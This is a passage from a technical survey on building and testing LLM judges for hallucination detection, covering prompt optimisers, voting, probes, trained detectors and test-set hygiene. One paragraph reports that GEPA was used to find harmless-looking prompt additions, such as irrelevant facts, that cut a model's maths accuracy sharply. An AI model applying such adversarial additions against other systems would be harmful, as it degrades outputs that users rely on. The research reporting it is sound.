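Some of the rewrites shown in ProTeGi are worse than the starting prompt. For Liar, the starting prompt told the judge to answer "Yes" if a statement was a lie, but one rewrite told it to answer "Yes" if the statement was true. In a task to detect attempts to bypass an AI system's safeguards, one error involved a question about child grooming, and the rewritten prompt told the judge to check only whether a message was about grooming. A criticism can also suggest the opposite of the change needed. After the judge wrongly flagged a comment as hate speech, the model criticized the prompt for covering only explicit hate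 speech. Broadening the definition to include implicit hate speech would probably produce more false alarms of this kind.

Testing removes many bad rewrites, so the method can still work. Across four classification tasks, ProTeGi improved F1 by an average of 15.3% over the starting prompt and 3.9% over a search that only paraphrased prompts. On Liar, the closest of the four to factuality checking, ProTeGi reached 64% accuracy, compared with 62% for paraphrasing. Scores on all four tasks peaked after about three steps.

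### Criticism passed through a chain of calls

Some hallucination judges use several calls to a model. The judge in *HalluScan*, for instance, splits a response into claims before checking them, so a wrong verdict can come from either step. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, handle this by passing criticism backwards through the chain. If a text *x* leads to an output *y*, which leads to a final evaluation L, they write the criticism of *x* as

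∂L/∂*x* = ∇LLM(*x*, *y*, ∂L/∂*y*)

∂L/∂*y* is a written criticism of *y*, and ∇LLM is a call to a language model that reads *x*, *y* and that criticism and explains how to improve *x*. Another call then uses the explanation to rewrite *x*. The notation comes from the calculus used to train neural networks, but the method computes no derivatives.

Suppose a response says "The drug helped adults but not children", and the claim splitter produces "The drug helped children". The checker correctly finds that the source doesn't support this claim, so the judge flags a faithful response. The criticism passes from the wrong verdict back through the checker and the claim to the splitter's prompt, which needs an instruction to preserve negations. The checker's prompt should stay the same, because the checker judged the claim correctly.

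Yuksekgonul and colleagues had GPT-4o criticise and rewrite prompts for GPT-3.5 over 12 rounds, using three training examples per round. They kept a rewrite only if it scored higher on a validation set. On an object-counting task, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%, compared with 84.9% for DSPy's random search over examples. The two methods tied on maths problems and word sorting, and none of the tasks tested the model as a judge.

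### The TruLens groundedness judge

Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* gives the most detailed account of this approach with a hallucination judge. The judge, which is part of TruLens, uses GPT-4o to rate how well a source supports a statement, from 0 to 3. Here, "positive" means grounded, so low precision means the judge passes many unsupported statements.

The examples that DSPy's optimisers added to the prompt apparently didn't generalise to new texts. TextGrad also failed when the team ran it on the whole LLM-AggreFact benchmark or a random sample of it, because the criticisms were inconsistent. This could happen if one batch of errors calls for a stricter judge and the next for a more lenient one. The team then made the feedback more consistent:

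1. They measured the judge's precision on each of the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact.
2. They chose RAGTruth for the optimisation, because precision was low there (0.57, compared with 0.62 overall) and it had many examples.
3. They had GPT-4o write a loss function, a score for errors, that penalised false positives most heavily.
4. They ran TextGrad for 15 iterations with this loss.

TextGrad added two sentences to the prompt. One begins "Be cautious of false positives" and reserves high scores for statements with clear supporting evidence. The other asks the judge to consider indirect or implicit evidence, so that it doesn't penalise claims merely because they lack explicit support. These are the results on about 11,000 held-out examples, with two competing judges for comparison:

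| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruLens, original prompt | 0.624 | 0.878 | 0.723 |
| TruLens, optimised prompt | 0.783 | 0.852 | 0.808 |
| MLflow's faithfulness judge | 0.669 | 0.890 | 0.755 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model trained for this task | 0.761 | 0.804 | 0.777 |

A warning about false positives could simply have made the judge stricter. To check, the results can be converted to the usual convention, with hallucinated as the positive class. According to Snowflake, the number of unsupported statements that the judge passed fell from 2,504 to 1,088. Combined with the recall figures and a total of 11,000 examples, this gives:

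| | Original prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements flagged | 61% | 84% |
| Supported statements flagged (false alarms) | 12% | 15% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The judge became stricter, but it also got better at telling supported statements from unsupported ones. If the threshold alone had moved, flagging 84% of the unsupported statements would have raised the false-alarm rate to about 33%. The two added sentences may have clarified which kinds of evidence count, much as a better definition does.

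The published counts are not quite consistent with the published recall. The judge wrongly flagged 561 supported statements with the original prompt, where recall was 0.878, and 624 with the optimised one, where recall was 0.852. These figures imply totals of about 4,595 and 4,202 supported statements, but the total should be the same for both prompts if they used the same test set. Perhaps the published precision, recall and F1 are averages over the 11 datasets, while the counts pool all the examples. That would also explain why all four F1 scores in the comparison are slightly lower than the published precision and recall imply. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because using either total for both prompts still gives a rise in d′ from about 1.4 to just over 2.0.

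This is also the developer's own account, and it gives no scores for the failed runs. The figures that led the team to target precision are identical to the original prompt's held-out results, so the team had probably seen those results before optimising. This leak from the test set is small, since it affected only the choice of goal and perhaps of dataset. The team also doesn't report trying a higher pass mark on the 0-to-3 scale, which would have been an easy way to improve precision, though it couldn't have improved d′ on its own.

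The same method can make a judge more lenient. The TruLens answer-relevance judge missed many relevant answers, and its optimised prompt warns about false negatives instead. Recall rose from 0.605 to 0.655, while precision fell only from 1.000 to 0.992.

### A pool of prompts with different strengths

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine written feedback with a different way of deciding which prompt to improve next. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto. For a hallucination judge, the method would work like this:

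1. Divide the labelled texts into a feedback set and a validation set, and score the starting prompt on every validation text.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few texts from the feedback set, saving the judge's reasoning and verdicts.
3. Add written feedback to each result, such as "The verdict was 'hallucinated', but the third paragraph of the source gives this date."
4. Have a language model read all this and revise the prompt.
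5. Run the revised prompt on the same texts. If it scores higher than its parent, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, and return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA sometimes picks a prompt that doesn't have the best average. Suppose there are eight validation texts. Prompt A is right on texts 1 to 7, prompt B on texts 1 to 5 and 8, and prompt C on texts 1 to 4. GEPA removes C, because A is right on everything that C gets right and more. It keeps B, because only B is right on text 8. It then picks A or B at random, in proportion to the number of texts on which each has the top score, so the probability is 7/13 for A and 6/13 for B. B may contain a useful rule that A lacks, and a search that always improved the prompt with the best average would never build on B.

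With the model Qwen3 8B, this selection rule gave an average score of 61.3 across four tasks, compared with 54.9 for always improving the best prompt and 54.0 for beam search. GEPA also beat MIPROv2 on all six tasks in the main comparison, with both models tested. The closest task to hallucination judging was HoVer, which involves verifying claims with retrieved documents. These are the scores on HoVer:

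| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 47.7 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| MIPROv2, instructions only | not tested | 51.3 |
| GEPA | 52.3 | 51.7 |

For GPT-4.1 Mini, using written feedback worked almost no better than MIPROv2's search over instructions. These scores also depend on whether the system finds the right documents, so they don't measure judging alone.

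*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests this more directly, on judges that look for fabricated or incorrect references in scientific papers. The judge sees only the reference and has no source document, so this is a test of factuality. On unseen references, Claude Haiku 4.5 with GEPA wrongly flagged 22.4% of the valid ones, down from 46.8%, but its recall also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.702 to 0.761.

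Most of this change was a shift in the threshold, as d′ rose only from about 1.2 to 1.4, much less than in the TruLens case. The shift could still be useful. If 20 of 1,000 references are fabricated, the original prompt flags about 476 for a person to check, including 17 of the fabricated ones, while the optimised prompt flags about 235, including 15. But a stronger model helped far more than a better prompt. On the benchmark's development set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a simple prompt caught 91.6% of the hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the valid ones, for a d′ of about 2.4.

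### When labels are scarce

All these methods need labelled texts. Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, start with no labels and choose which texts people should label. In each round, the program looks for texts on which the judge is uncertain and that differ from one another. It measures uncertainty *U* by how much the judge's score varies across four temperatures and five paraphrases of the text. It measures diversity *H* by how evenly the selection covers clusters of similar texts. Then it looks for weights *w* between 0 and 1 that maximise

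λ Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ + (1 − λ) *H*

where λ sets the balance between the two goals. People label the texts with the highest weights, a language model compares the labels with the judge's scores, and another call rewrites the prompt.

On a health coaching chatbot and a set of news summaries, this method needed labels for about 16% of the training texts to match the results that other ways of choosing texts reached with 32–50%. The scores included how consistent the summaries were with their articles and how well the chatbot's replies used the user's own information. But selecting 33 texts from 1,000 unlabelled ones takes about 9,000 extra judge calls per round, which makes sense only if labels are expensive. In some experiments the error rose again in later rounds, so Zhen and colleagues recommend stopping after about five rounds.

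Why the method works is less clear. The paper's pseudocode generates the uncertainty scores at random, which contradicts the text, so the contribution of uncertainty is unknown. The paper measured success by the average squared difference from human scores, which a judge can reduce just by shifting all its scores up or down. The published starting prompt asks for a score from 0 to 5, although people rated the summaries from 1 to 5, so some of the early improvement may come from correcting the scale. Focusing on uncertain texts can also miss mistakes the judge makes confidently. If it confidently passes every true but unsupported addition, its scores on those texts won't vary, and only the diversity term can select them for a person to review.

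With a few dozen labels, using them as examples may work better than using them to write criticism. *INSTAJUDGE* (Jang and Silavong, 2025) compared the two approaches, with GPT-4o judging topic labels and chatbot answers. Its library can rewrite instructions with DSPy or with AdalFlow, a library based on TextGrad. It also has its own method for choosing examples. The method draws ten sets of eight labelled texts, each with roughly the same mix of labels as the training data, and adds the set on which the judge made the most mistakes to the prompt. This takes only 80 judge calls.

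These are averages of the 11 scores in the main comparison, nine of them correlations with human ratings and two F1 scores:

| What changed | With DSPy | With AdalFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Instruction only | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Examples only | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.52 | 0.46 |

In both libraries, choosing examples helped more than rewriting the instruction. Jang and Silavong report an average relative gain of 64% from doing both, but some of the starting scores were very low. For instance, one correlation rose from 0.045 to 0.261.

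In one task, the judge had to decide whether retrieved documents were sufficient to answer a question. Its inputs averaged 6,100 tokens, and no method clearly helped. Rewriting the instruction with DSPy lowered the correlation from 0.395 to 0.356. None of the tasks was hallucination detection, but a hallucination judge that compares answers with long documents could have the same difficulty.

### Long and over-specific prompts

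An optimiser that adds a rule for every batch of errors can produce a very long prompt. For one step in a question-answering system, GEPA turned a one-line instruction into a page of advice that included the search query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". Such an example might illustrate a general point, but it helps little with questions about other topics. A hallucination judge's prompt could similarly end up with rules about the companies or drugs in the training texts.

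The prompts that Agrawal and colleagues produced with GEPA were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, because MIPROv2 adds worked examples. They also used GEPA to search for harmless-looking additions that would make a prompt worse. Adding irrelevant facts such as "honey never spoils" to a maths prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. With these additions, the model ended most responses with the placeholder text from the format instruction instead of an answer. A judge that did the same would return unreadable verdicts.

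A few precautions are easy to take. Kobs and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to keep prompts concise and generally applicable, and their best prompts were one or two sentences long. A developer can also delete each added rule in turn, rescore the prompt and keep only the rules that improve the score. The test texts should cover different subjects from the training texts, to reveal rules that work only on familiar subjects. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) proposes a protocol of this kind, with several runs from different random seeds.

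### Criticism that justifies wrong labels

ProTeGi tells the language model that the judge's prompt "gets the following examples wrong" and asks for reasons. If the label is wrong and the judge is right, the model will still look for a fault in the prompt. Suppose the museum answer had given a total of 600 tickets and an annotator had missed the mistake. The judge would correctly flag the answer, but the model might then suggest that the prompt should allow approximate figures. A judge that followed this reasonable-sounding suggestion would miss real hallucinations.

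Such cases are common among the errors that these methods use, because a judge's apparent errors include every wrong label that it didn't reproduce. If a share ε of the labels is wrong and the judge is right on a share *a* of the texts, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, then wrong labels account for this share of the apparent errors:

ε*a* / (ε*a* + (1 − ε)(1 − *a*))

If 5% of the labels are wrong and the judge is right 90% of the time, 32% of the judge's apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. That share rises to 50% for a judge that is right 95% of the time, so the feedback gets worse as the judge improves. At the 16.9% label error rate that Nahum and colleagues found for summaries, the share for a 90% accurate judge would be almost two thirds.

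GEPA's pool adds a further risk: if only one prompt reproduces a wrong label, it gets the top score on that text, so GEPA keeps it and may build on it. Choosing the final prompt by average score limits the damage but doesn't remove rules that later prompts have inherited from such a prompt.

Disagreements about definitions can have the same effect as wrong labels. Kim and colleagues point out that people disagree on whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue is a hallucinated reference, and that changing the definition changes which judge ranks first. An optimiser would write a convincing rule for whichever definition the labels follow.

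Having another model check the criticism may help a little. *TextualVerifier* (2025) adds such a check to TextGrad, using several versions of each reasoning step and a majority vote. This raised the score in one test from 68.2% to 70.4% and took about six extra calls. But a checker that assumes the labels are correct will accept any criticism that explains them well. Language models can also replace the human graders. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a "meta-judge" grades the output of judge prompts that GEPA has optimised. If the meta-judge makes the same mistakes as the judge, a prompt can score well with both models and still produce judgements that people disagree with.

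It is safer for a person to read the disagreements before the optimiser uses them, and to correct or remove the wrong labels. If the judge is 90% accurate and 5% of the labels are wrong, the person needs to check only about 14 of every 100 texts. They can also explain why each remaining label is correct, and GEPA can use these explanations as feedback. In the museum example, the note "500 is the sum of the two figures in the source" would have led directly to the better rewrite.

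## Detectors that rely less on one wording

A judge that uses a single prompt has that prompt's weaknesses, even if the developer chose it carefully. A developer can depend less on one wording by combining the verdicts of several prompts, replacing some of a prompt's words with numbers learned in training, or training a model specifically to detect hallucinations.

### Voting and averaging

Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of texts and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 89.6% of texts, because all three judges are right on 51.2% (0.8³) and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If the three always err on the same texts, the majority is right on 80%, the same as a single judge.

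Rewordings of one prompt are much closer to the second case. Two judges with accuracy *a* and independent errors would disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of the texts, which is 32% when *a* is 0.8. If they actually disagree on a share *d*, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = 1 − *d* / (2*a*(1 − *a*))

If rewording changes 4.4% of verdicts, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found for Claude Haiku 4.5, a judge that is right 80% of the time has a ρ of 0.86. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as *k* correlated ones:

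*n*eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Three such prompts are equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges. Taking their majority vote can raise accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, with the full gain only if the majority is right on every text where the prompts disagree. The main benefit of voting is stability, because if the developer replaces one of the three wordings, a verdict can change only where the other two disagree.

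Sending one prompt several times reduces decoding noise instead. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), which is about comparing answers, averages eight scores from one request for this reason. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, calculate the effect of repetition for a judge that passes a hallucinated answer with probability *q* on each independent call. A majority of *K* calls passes it with a probability of at most

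e^(−2*K*(½ − *q*)²)

when *q* is below one half. With *q* = 0.25, the exact probability falls to 16% with three calls and 1.2% with 17. Rautenberg and Schippkus confirmed their formulas with a synthetic judge, a program that flipped the correct label at random a quarter of the time. A real judge has a different *q* for every text. If it passes a particular hallucinated summary on 90% of calls, a majority of three calls will pass it 97% of the time, so repetition can't correct a mistake that comes from the wording.

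Averaging probabilities and counting votes can give different verdicts. If three prompts return hallucination probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, a majority vote with a threshold of 0.5 passes the text, but the average of 0.62 flags it. With yes-or-no verdicts, the decision threshold is the number of votes required to flag a text. Suppose each of three prompts catches 80% of hallucinated texts and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones, with independent errors. Requiring only one vote catches 99% of hallucinated texts but also flags 49% of clean ones. Requiring all three catches 51% of hallucinated texts and flags fewer than 1% of clean ones.

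The prompts also need to use the same definition of hallucination. If two prompts check for faithfulness and one checks for factual accuracy, the first two can outvote the third whenever a response adds a true claim that the source doesn't support.

### Experiments with combined judges

Combining judges was already common in the SHROOM competition. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) lists one entry that gave several models different roles and others that combined different models. Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, tested combinations of prompts more systematically, on summaries. They used GPT-4 to write the prompts, most of which asked whether the article supported each claim in the summary. These are the balanced accuracies of the five best prompts with GPT-4 Turbo, in percent:

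| Prompt | AggreFact-XSum (news) | HaluEval summaries | TofuEval MediaSum (interviews) | TofuEval MeetingBank (meetings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 60.2 | 73.2 |
| 2 | 68.4 | 68.7 | 61.4 | 70.3 |
| 3 | 66.8 | 72.7 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| 4 | 62.8 | 66.4 | 66.6 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 61.8 | 68.2 | 61.8 | 67.6 |

Prompt 1 was the best of the five on news and meetings but the worst on interviews, so a developer who tested the prompts on news summaries would have picked the wrong one for interviews.

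Chandler and colleagues then fed the verdicts into 16 combining methods, from a plain majority vote to decision trees. They trained each method on labelled summaries from datasets other than the one they tested it on. Combinations of prompts could substantially outperform the best single prompt. The method that most often performed best was LabelModel, which estimates how reliable each prompt is and weights its votes accordingly. Going from five prompts to nine did not consistently improve the results, probably because the extra four ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

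Some of this gain may come from a better threshold rather than from independent errors. The single prompts passed too many flawed summaries. On the interviews, prompt 2 passed 96% of the consistent summaries, and its balanced accuracy implies that it caught only 27% of the flawed ones. A trained combination can learn to flag a summary when only one or two prompts mark it as flawed, which would catch more flawed summaries even if the prompts mostly produced the same errors.

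Different models also share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a claim against a source. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and this number changed little across three variants of the prompt. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two further datasets, the majority vote did 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than the best model.

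Kohli's test is harder for panels than most hallucination checks would be. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items were those people disagreed on most. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes closest to comparing a change of prompt with a change of model. Five small open models each chose the better of two answers with two styles of prompt, one that asked for a direct choice and one that asked for ratings first. These ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two judges' errors were no more correlated when they shared a prompt style than when they didn't. The paper also compares judges within and across model families. Each family had only one model, so two judges from the same family were the same model with different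 prompts. Neither changing the prompt nor changing the model was reliably better at making errors less correlated. One model's errors under two prompts were slightly less correlated than different models' errors on one dataset (by 0.08), but clearly more correlated on another (by 0.19).

Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on one set of answer pairs, and a majority vote among them was right on 93.3%. On a set about safety, the majority vote was right on 68.0% of pairs, below the judges' average of 71%.

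Hossain and colleagues also designed voting rules that give less weight to judges that make similar errors, and a program that picks a rule using 100 labelled examples. The program picked plain majority voting on each of eight factuality datasets from LLM-AggreFact, so majority voting is a sensible default for a developer who wants to combine a few prompts.

### Asking a question and ignoring the answer

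A written verdict leaves out much of what a model computes. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, here "hallucinated" or "correct", from these numbers.

*Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines probes with written prompts. Its method, PRISM, places a statement inside a question, such as "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?", and trains the probe on the hidden state of the last token, ignoring the model's reply. Without a question, hidden states largely reflect the statement's topic, so a probe trained on statements about animals does badly on statements about cities. Adding the question makes the difference between the hidden states of true and false statements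 larger and more similar across topics.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect to choose among ten questions that GPT-4o had written. They drew a line from the average hidden state of false statements to that of true ones and calculated

*R* = (variance along this line) / (total variance)

*R* was 0.07 without a question and between 0.09 and 0.15 with one. With Llama 2 7B, the accuracy of a simple probe on unfamiliar topics rose from 55.7% without a question to between 69.3% and 77.5% with one. Accuracy still depended on the wording, with a gap of eight points between the best and worst questions. The question with the highest *R* had the third-highest accuracy, at 75.2%.

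The model's own yes-or-no answers were right only 61.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's hidden states contain information about truth that its answers don't reflect. But they took whichever of "Yes" and "No" was more probable, without adjusting the threshold, so a bias towards one answer could explain part of the gap.

### Prompt vectors

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, train part of the prompt as well as the probe. A language model converts every token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, before the first layer. PEP inserts a few extra vectors that don't correspond to any words and adjusts them as follows:

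1. Pass the prompt vectors, the question and the answer through the model, and read the hidden state *u* at a chosen layer and token.
2. Calculate the probability of a hallucination as σ(*w* · *u*), where *w* holds the probe's weights and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. Compare this probability with the label to get a loss *L*, which is large when the probability is far from the label.
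4. Calculate the gradient ∂*L*/∂*p* for each prompt vector *p*, which gives the direction of change that would increase the loss fastest, and take a small step of size η the other way: *p* ← *p* − η ∂*L*/∂*p*.
5. Update *w* in the same way and repeat with more examples. The language model itself never changes.

Unlike TextGrad's written criticism, these gradients are real derivatives. To calculate them, the program works backwards from *u* through the model's layers to the prompt vectors. This requires the model's weights, so a developer who can only send text to a commercial model can't calculate them. Qwen3 8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so ten prompt vectors and the probe add only about 45,000 trained values to the model's 8 billion weights.

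Mrykhin and Malykh tested three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia (TriviaQA), school maths (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). A program labelled each model's own answers by comparing them with the known correct ones, so this tests factuality without a source. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

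| Model | TriviaQA: probe | TriviaQA: PEP | GSM8K: probe | GSM8K: PEP | MedQA: probe | MedQA: PEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.514 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.776 | 0.839 | 0.700 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.755 | 0.868 | 0.704 | 0.783 | 0.737 | 0.838 |

PEP beat the ordinary linear probe in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, the smallest model on medical questions, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

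A version of PEP that ran before the model had written its answer also beat the ordinary probe in eight of nine cases, even though that probe had seen the answer. This suggests that PEP partly detects questions the model is likely to get wrong, which is useful for a warning but different from finding an error in a given text. Mrykhin and Malykh also didn't compare PEP with a probe that follows a written question. Every written question in the PRISM experiment helped, so it is unclear how much PEP gains from training its vectors.

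PEP has no wording to paraphrase, but it returns only a number, with no written verdict or reason. A developer also can't read the vectors to find out which definition of hallucination they encode. Changing that definition means relabelling the examples and training again. The experiments used between 6,473 and 10,000 labelled answers per dataset. Training took about 85 minutes on one high-end GPU for Qwen3 8B on trivia and 27 hours for the 32B model on maths.

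### Dedicated detectors

A developer can also train a whole model to detect hallucinations. Entailment models estimate whether one text follows from another. MiniCheck, which has 7 billion parameters, estimates whether a claim follows from a document. Lynx is an open detector from the researchers who built HaluBench. Developers who use an off-the-shelf detector like these do not need to write a judge prompt.

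In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several such detectors with prompted judges on 12 tasks, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact. They trained their own detector, also called FaithLens, from Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. First, they had DeepSeek-V3.2 write explanations for publicly available labelled examples, discarded the examples where DeepSeek's verdict contradicted the label, and trained the model on the rest. The second stage rewarded the model for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a model not trained for this task to the right verdict.

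| Detector | Average macro F1 | Standard deviation across tasks | Training examples | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 86.1 | 5.9 | none | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, prompted | 84.4 | 5.1 | none | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 83.0 | 6.5 | none | $11.40 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 4.6 | 28,000 | $0.10 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | 7.5 | 35,000 | not given |
| FactCG | 78.2 | 7.0 | 52,000 | not given |
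| AlignScore | 75.6 | 12.0 | 4.7 million | not given |

FaithLens matched GPT-5.2 at less than a hundredth of the price. Its 0.3-point lead means little, because the study gives only one score for each judge, and a different prompt could change a score by more than that. For example, Snowflake added two sentences to the TruLens judge's prompt and raised its F1 on LLM-AggreFact by 8.5 points, enough to overtake MiniCheck.

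The saving also depends on which judge the developer would otherwise use. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found a 49-fold range in price among eight judges and no relation between price and accuracy. In *HalluJudge* (2026), which checks comments on computer code, one call with the simplest prompt cost 0.4 cents with GPT-5.1 and 0.9 cents with Gemini 3. Voting over three wordings would roughly triple those costs. Entailment models can be far smaller than FaithLens. The one in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has 435 million parameters and needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory. Faujdar and Kadvani ran a 184-million-parameter model on a laptop and checked about four texts a second.

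In a more recent comparison, *FlashAttention with Statistics* tested prompted judges, dedicated detectors and probes on three datasets of answers with sources. The probes read both hidden states and attention, which is how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. These are the AUROC scores:

| Detector | RAGTruth (questions) | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.786 |
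| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.824 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.881 | 0.822 | 0.751 |
| HHEM-2.1, a small detector | 0.852 | 0.703 | 0.726 |

Probing Qwen3-8B worked better than prompting it on all three datasets. The difference was much larger for the two smallest models. Qwen3 0.6B, for example, scored about 0.5 or lower when prompted, no better than chance, but between 0.80 and 0.87 with a probe. Still, prompting the newer Qwen3.5-9B worked better than MiniCheck on every dataset and gave the best result of all on RAGTruth.

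The probes had an advantage because they were trained on examples from the same dataset as the test. The judges used such examples only to choose one of four prompts and a threshold, and MiniCheck was not trained on these datasets. The choice of prompt still mattered for the judges, as each of the four prompts was the best for at least one of the nine models.

Prompted judges are easier to adapt than entailment models. A developer can add a sentence that permits true background facts and test it on a few hundred labeled examples the same day. An entailment model can't take such an instruction. The one that Valjakka and colleagues tested flagged nearly every correct answer, and fixing that would require longer references or retraining on labels that follow the other definition.

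### Sensitivity to data, format and questions

Trained detectors depend much less on wording, but they depend on their training data instead. Mrykhin and Malykh trained PEP on two of their datasets and tested it on the third, using Gemma 3 12B. Its AUROC was 0.63 on trivia, 0.53 on medical questions and 0.52 on maths, and the ordinary probe was no better overall. *FlashAttention with Statistics* tested a version of Lookback Lens, which measures how much attention a model gives to the prompt. The detector's score fell by 0.15 on average, to chance level, when it was moved from one part of HaluBench to the others.

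One reason is that a detector can learn a dataset's style instead of checking the source, as in HaluEval. A simple classifier given only the words of the answers in HaluBench, not the documents, reached an AUROC of 0.84, so the researchers had to filter the dataset before using it as a test.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. Chandler and colleagues tested five detectors that output a score and found that the best threshold for each varied widely. Balanced accuracy fell substantially when they chose the threshold using other datasets or set it at the middle of the scale. A developer who adopts a ready-made detector therefore still needs some labelled texts of the kind it will check.

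The format of the input can matter as much as the wording of a prompt. When Faujdar and Kadvani's entailment model was given only the first 800 characters of each source document, its AUROC on HaluEval summaries was 0.567, close to chance. The AUROC rose to 0.629 with 1,600 characters but fell to 0.577 with 3,200, because many inputs then exceeded the length the model was configured for. Splitting the documents into pieces and checking each summary sentence against every piece raised the AUROC to 0.683 but took about 20 times as much computation.

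Some trained detectors still take a written question, and their results can depend on its wording. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a model trained to give calibrated probabilities for decisions. On RAGTruth, its AUROC was 0.788 with a generic question and 0.880 with one about faithfulness. On LLM-AggreFact and SummEdits, a set of edited summaries, its scores with the best generic question and the best specific question differed by no more than 0.03.

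A trained detector and a prompted judge can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, in grading with rubrics, prompted judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. Faujdar and Kadvani had more success averaging their entailment model's scores with a measure of textual similarity. On question answering, AUROC rose from 0.821 for the best single method to 0.873, and on dialogue it rose from 0.713 to 0.749. But the similarity measure helped because HaluEval's constructed hallucinations tend to resemble the source more than the correct answers do, and natural hallucinations may not share that pattern.

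## Testing the chosen prompt and keeping it reliable

A search produces one judge prompt and a development score that is probably too high. The developer then needs to test the prompt on texts not used in the search, and test it again when the texts or the judge model change.

### Keeping the test set separate

The held-out test set should stay untouched until the developer has settled on the prompt, the model and the decision threshold. When Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, gave a prompt optimiser the test examples as feedback, accuracy on those examples was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them. Even without this leak, gains were smaller on the test examples. Across 17 optimised prompts for tasks such as legal classification and maths, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation examples but 5.2 on the test examples. Of the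 12 prompts that improved validation accuracy, three lowered test accuracy.

A random split can also leak if several texts share a source. RAGTruth, for example, contains six models' responses to the same article. If some of these go into the development set and others into the test set, an optimiser can add a rule about that article to the prompt and raise the scores on both sets. A source document and all its responses should therefore stay on the same side of the split, along with any near-copies, such as another newspaper's version of the same agency story.

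*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* also split its tasks by subject, with 500 test tasks on 254 topics that did not appear during optimisation. The agent's average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks. *TextReg* (2026) warns that an optimised prompt can do well on held-out texts from the same source and still do worse on related tasks.

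### Comparing the old and new prompts

The developer should run the old and new prompts on the same test texts and count two things: the texts that the new prompt fixes (*b*) and the texts that it breaks (*c*). McNemar's test asks how often a split at least as uneven as *b* to *c* would occur if each disagreement were a coin toss. With more than about 25 disagreements, the usual approximation is

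χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the prompts are equally accurate, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. With fewer disagreements, the developer can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

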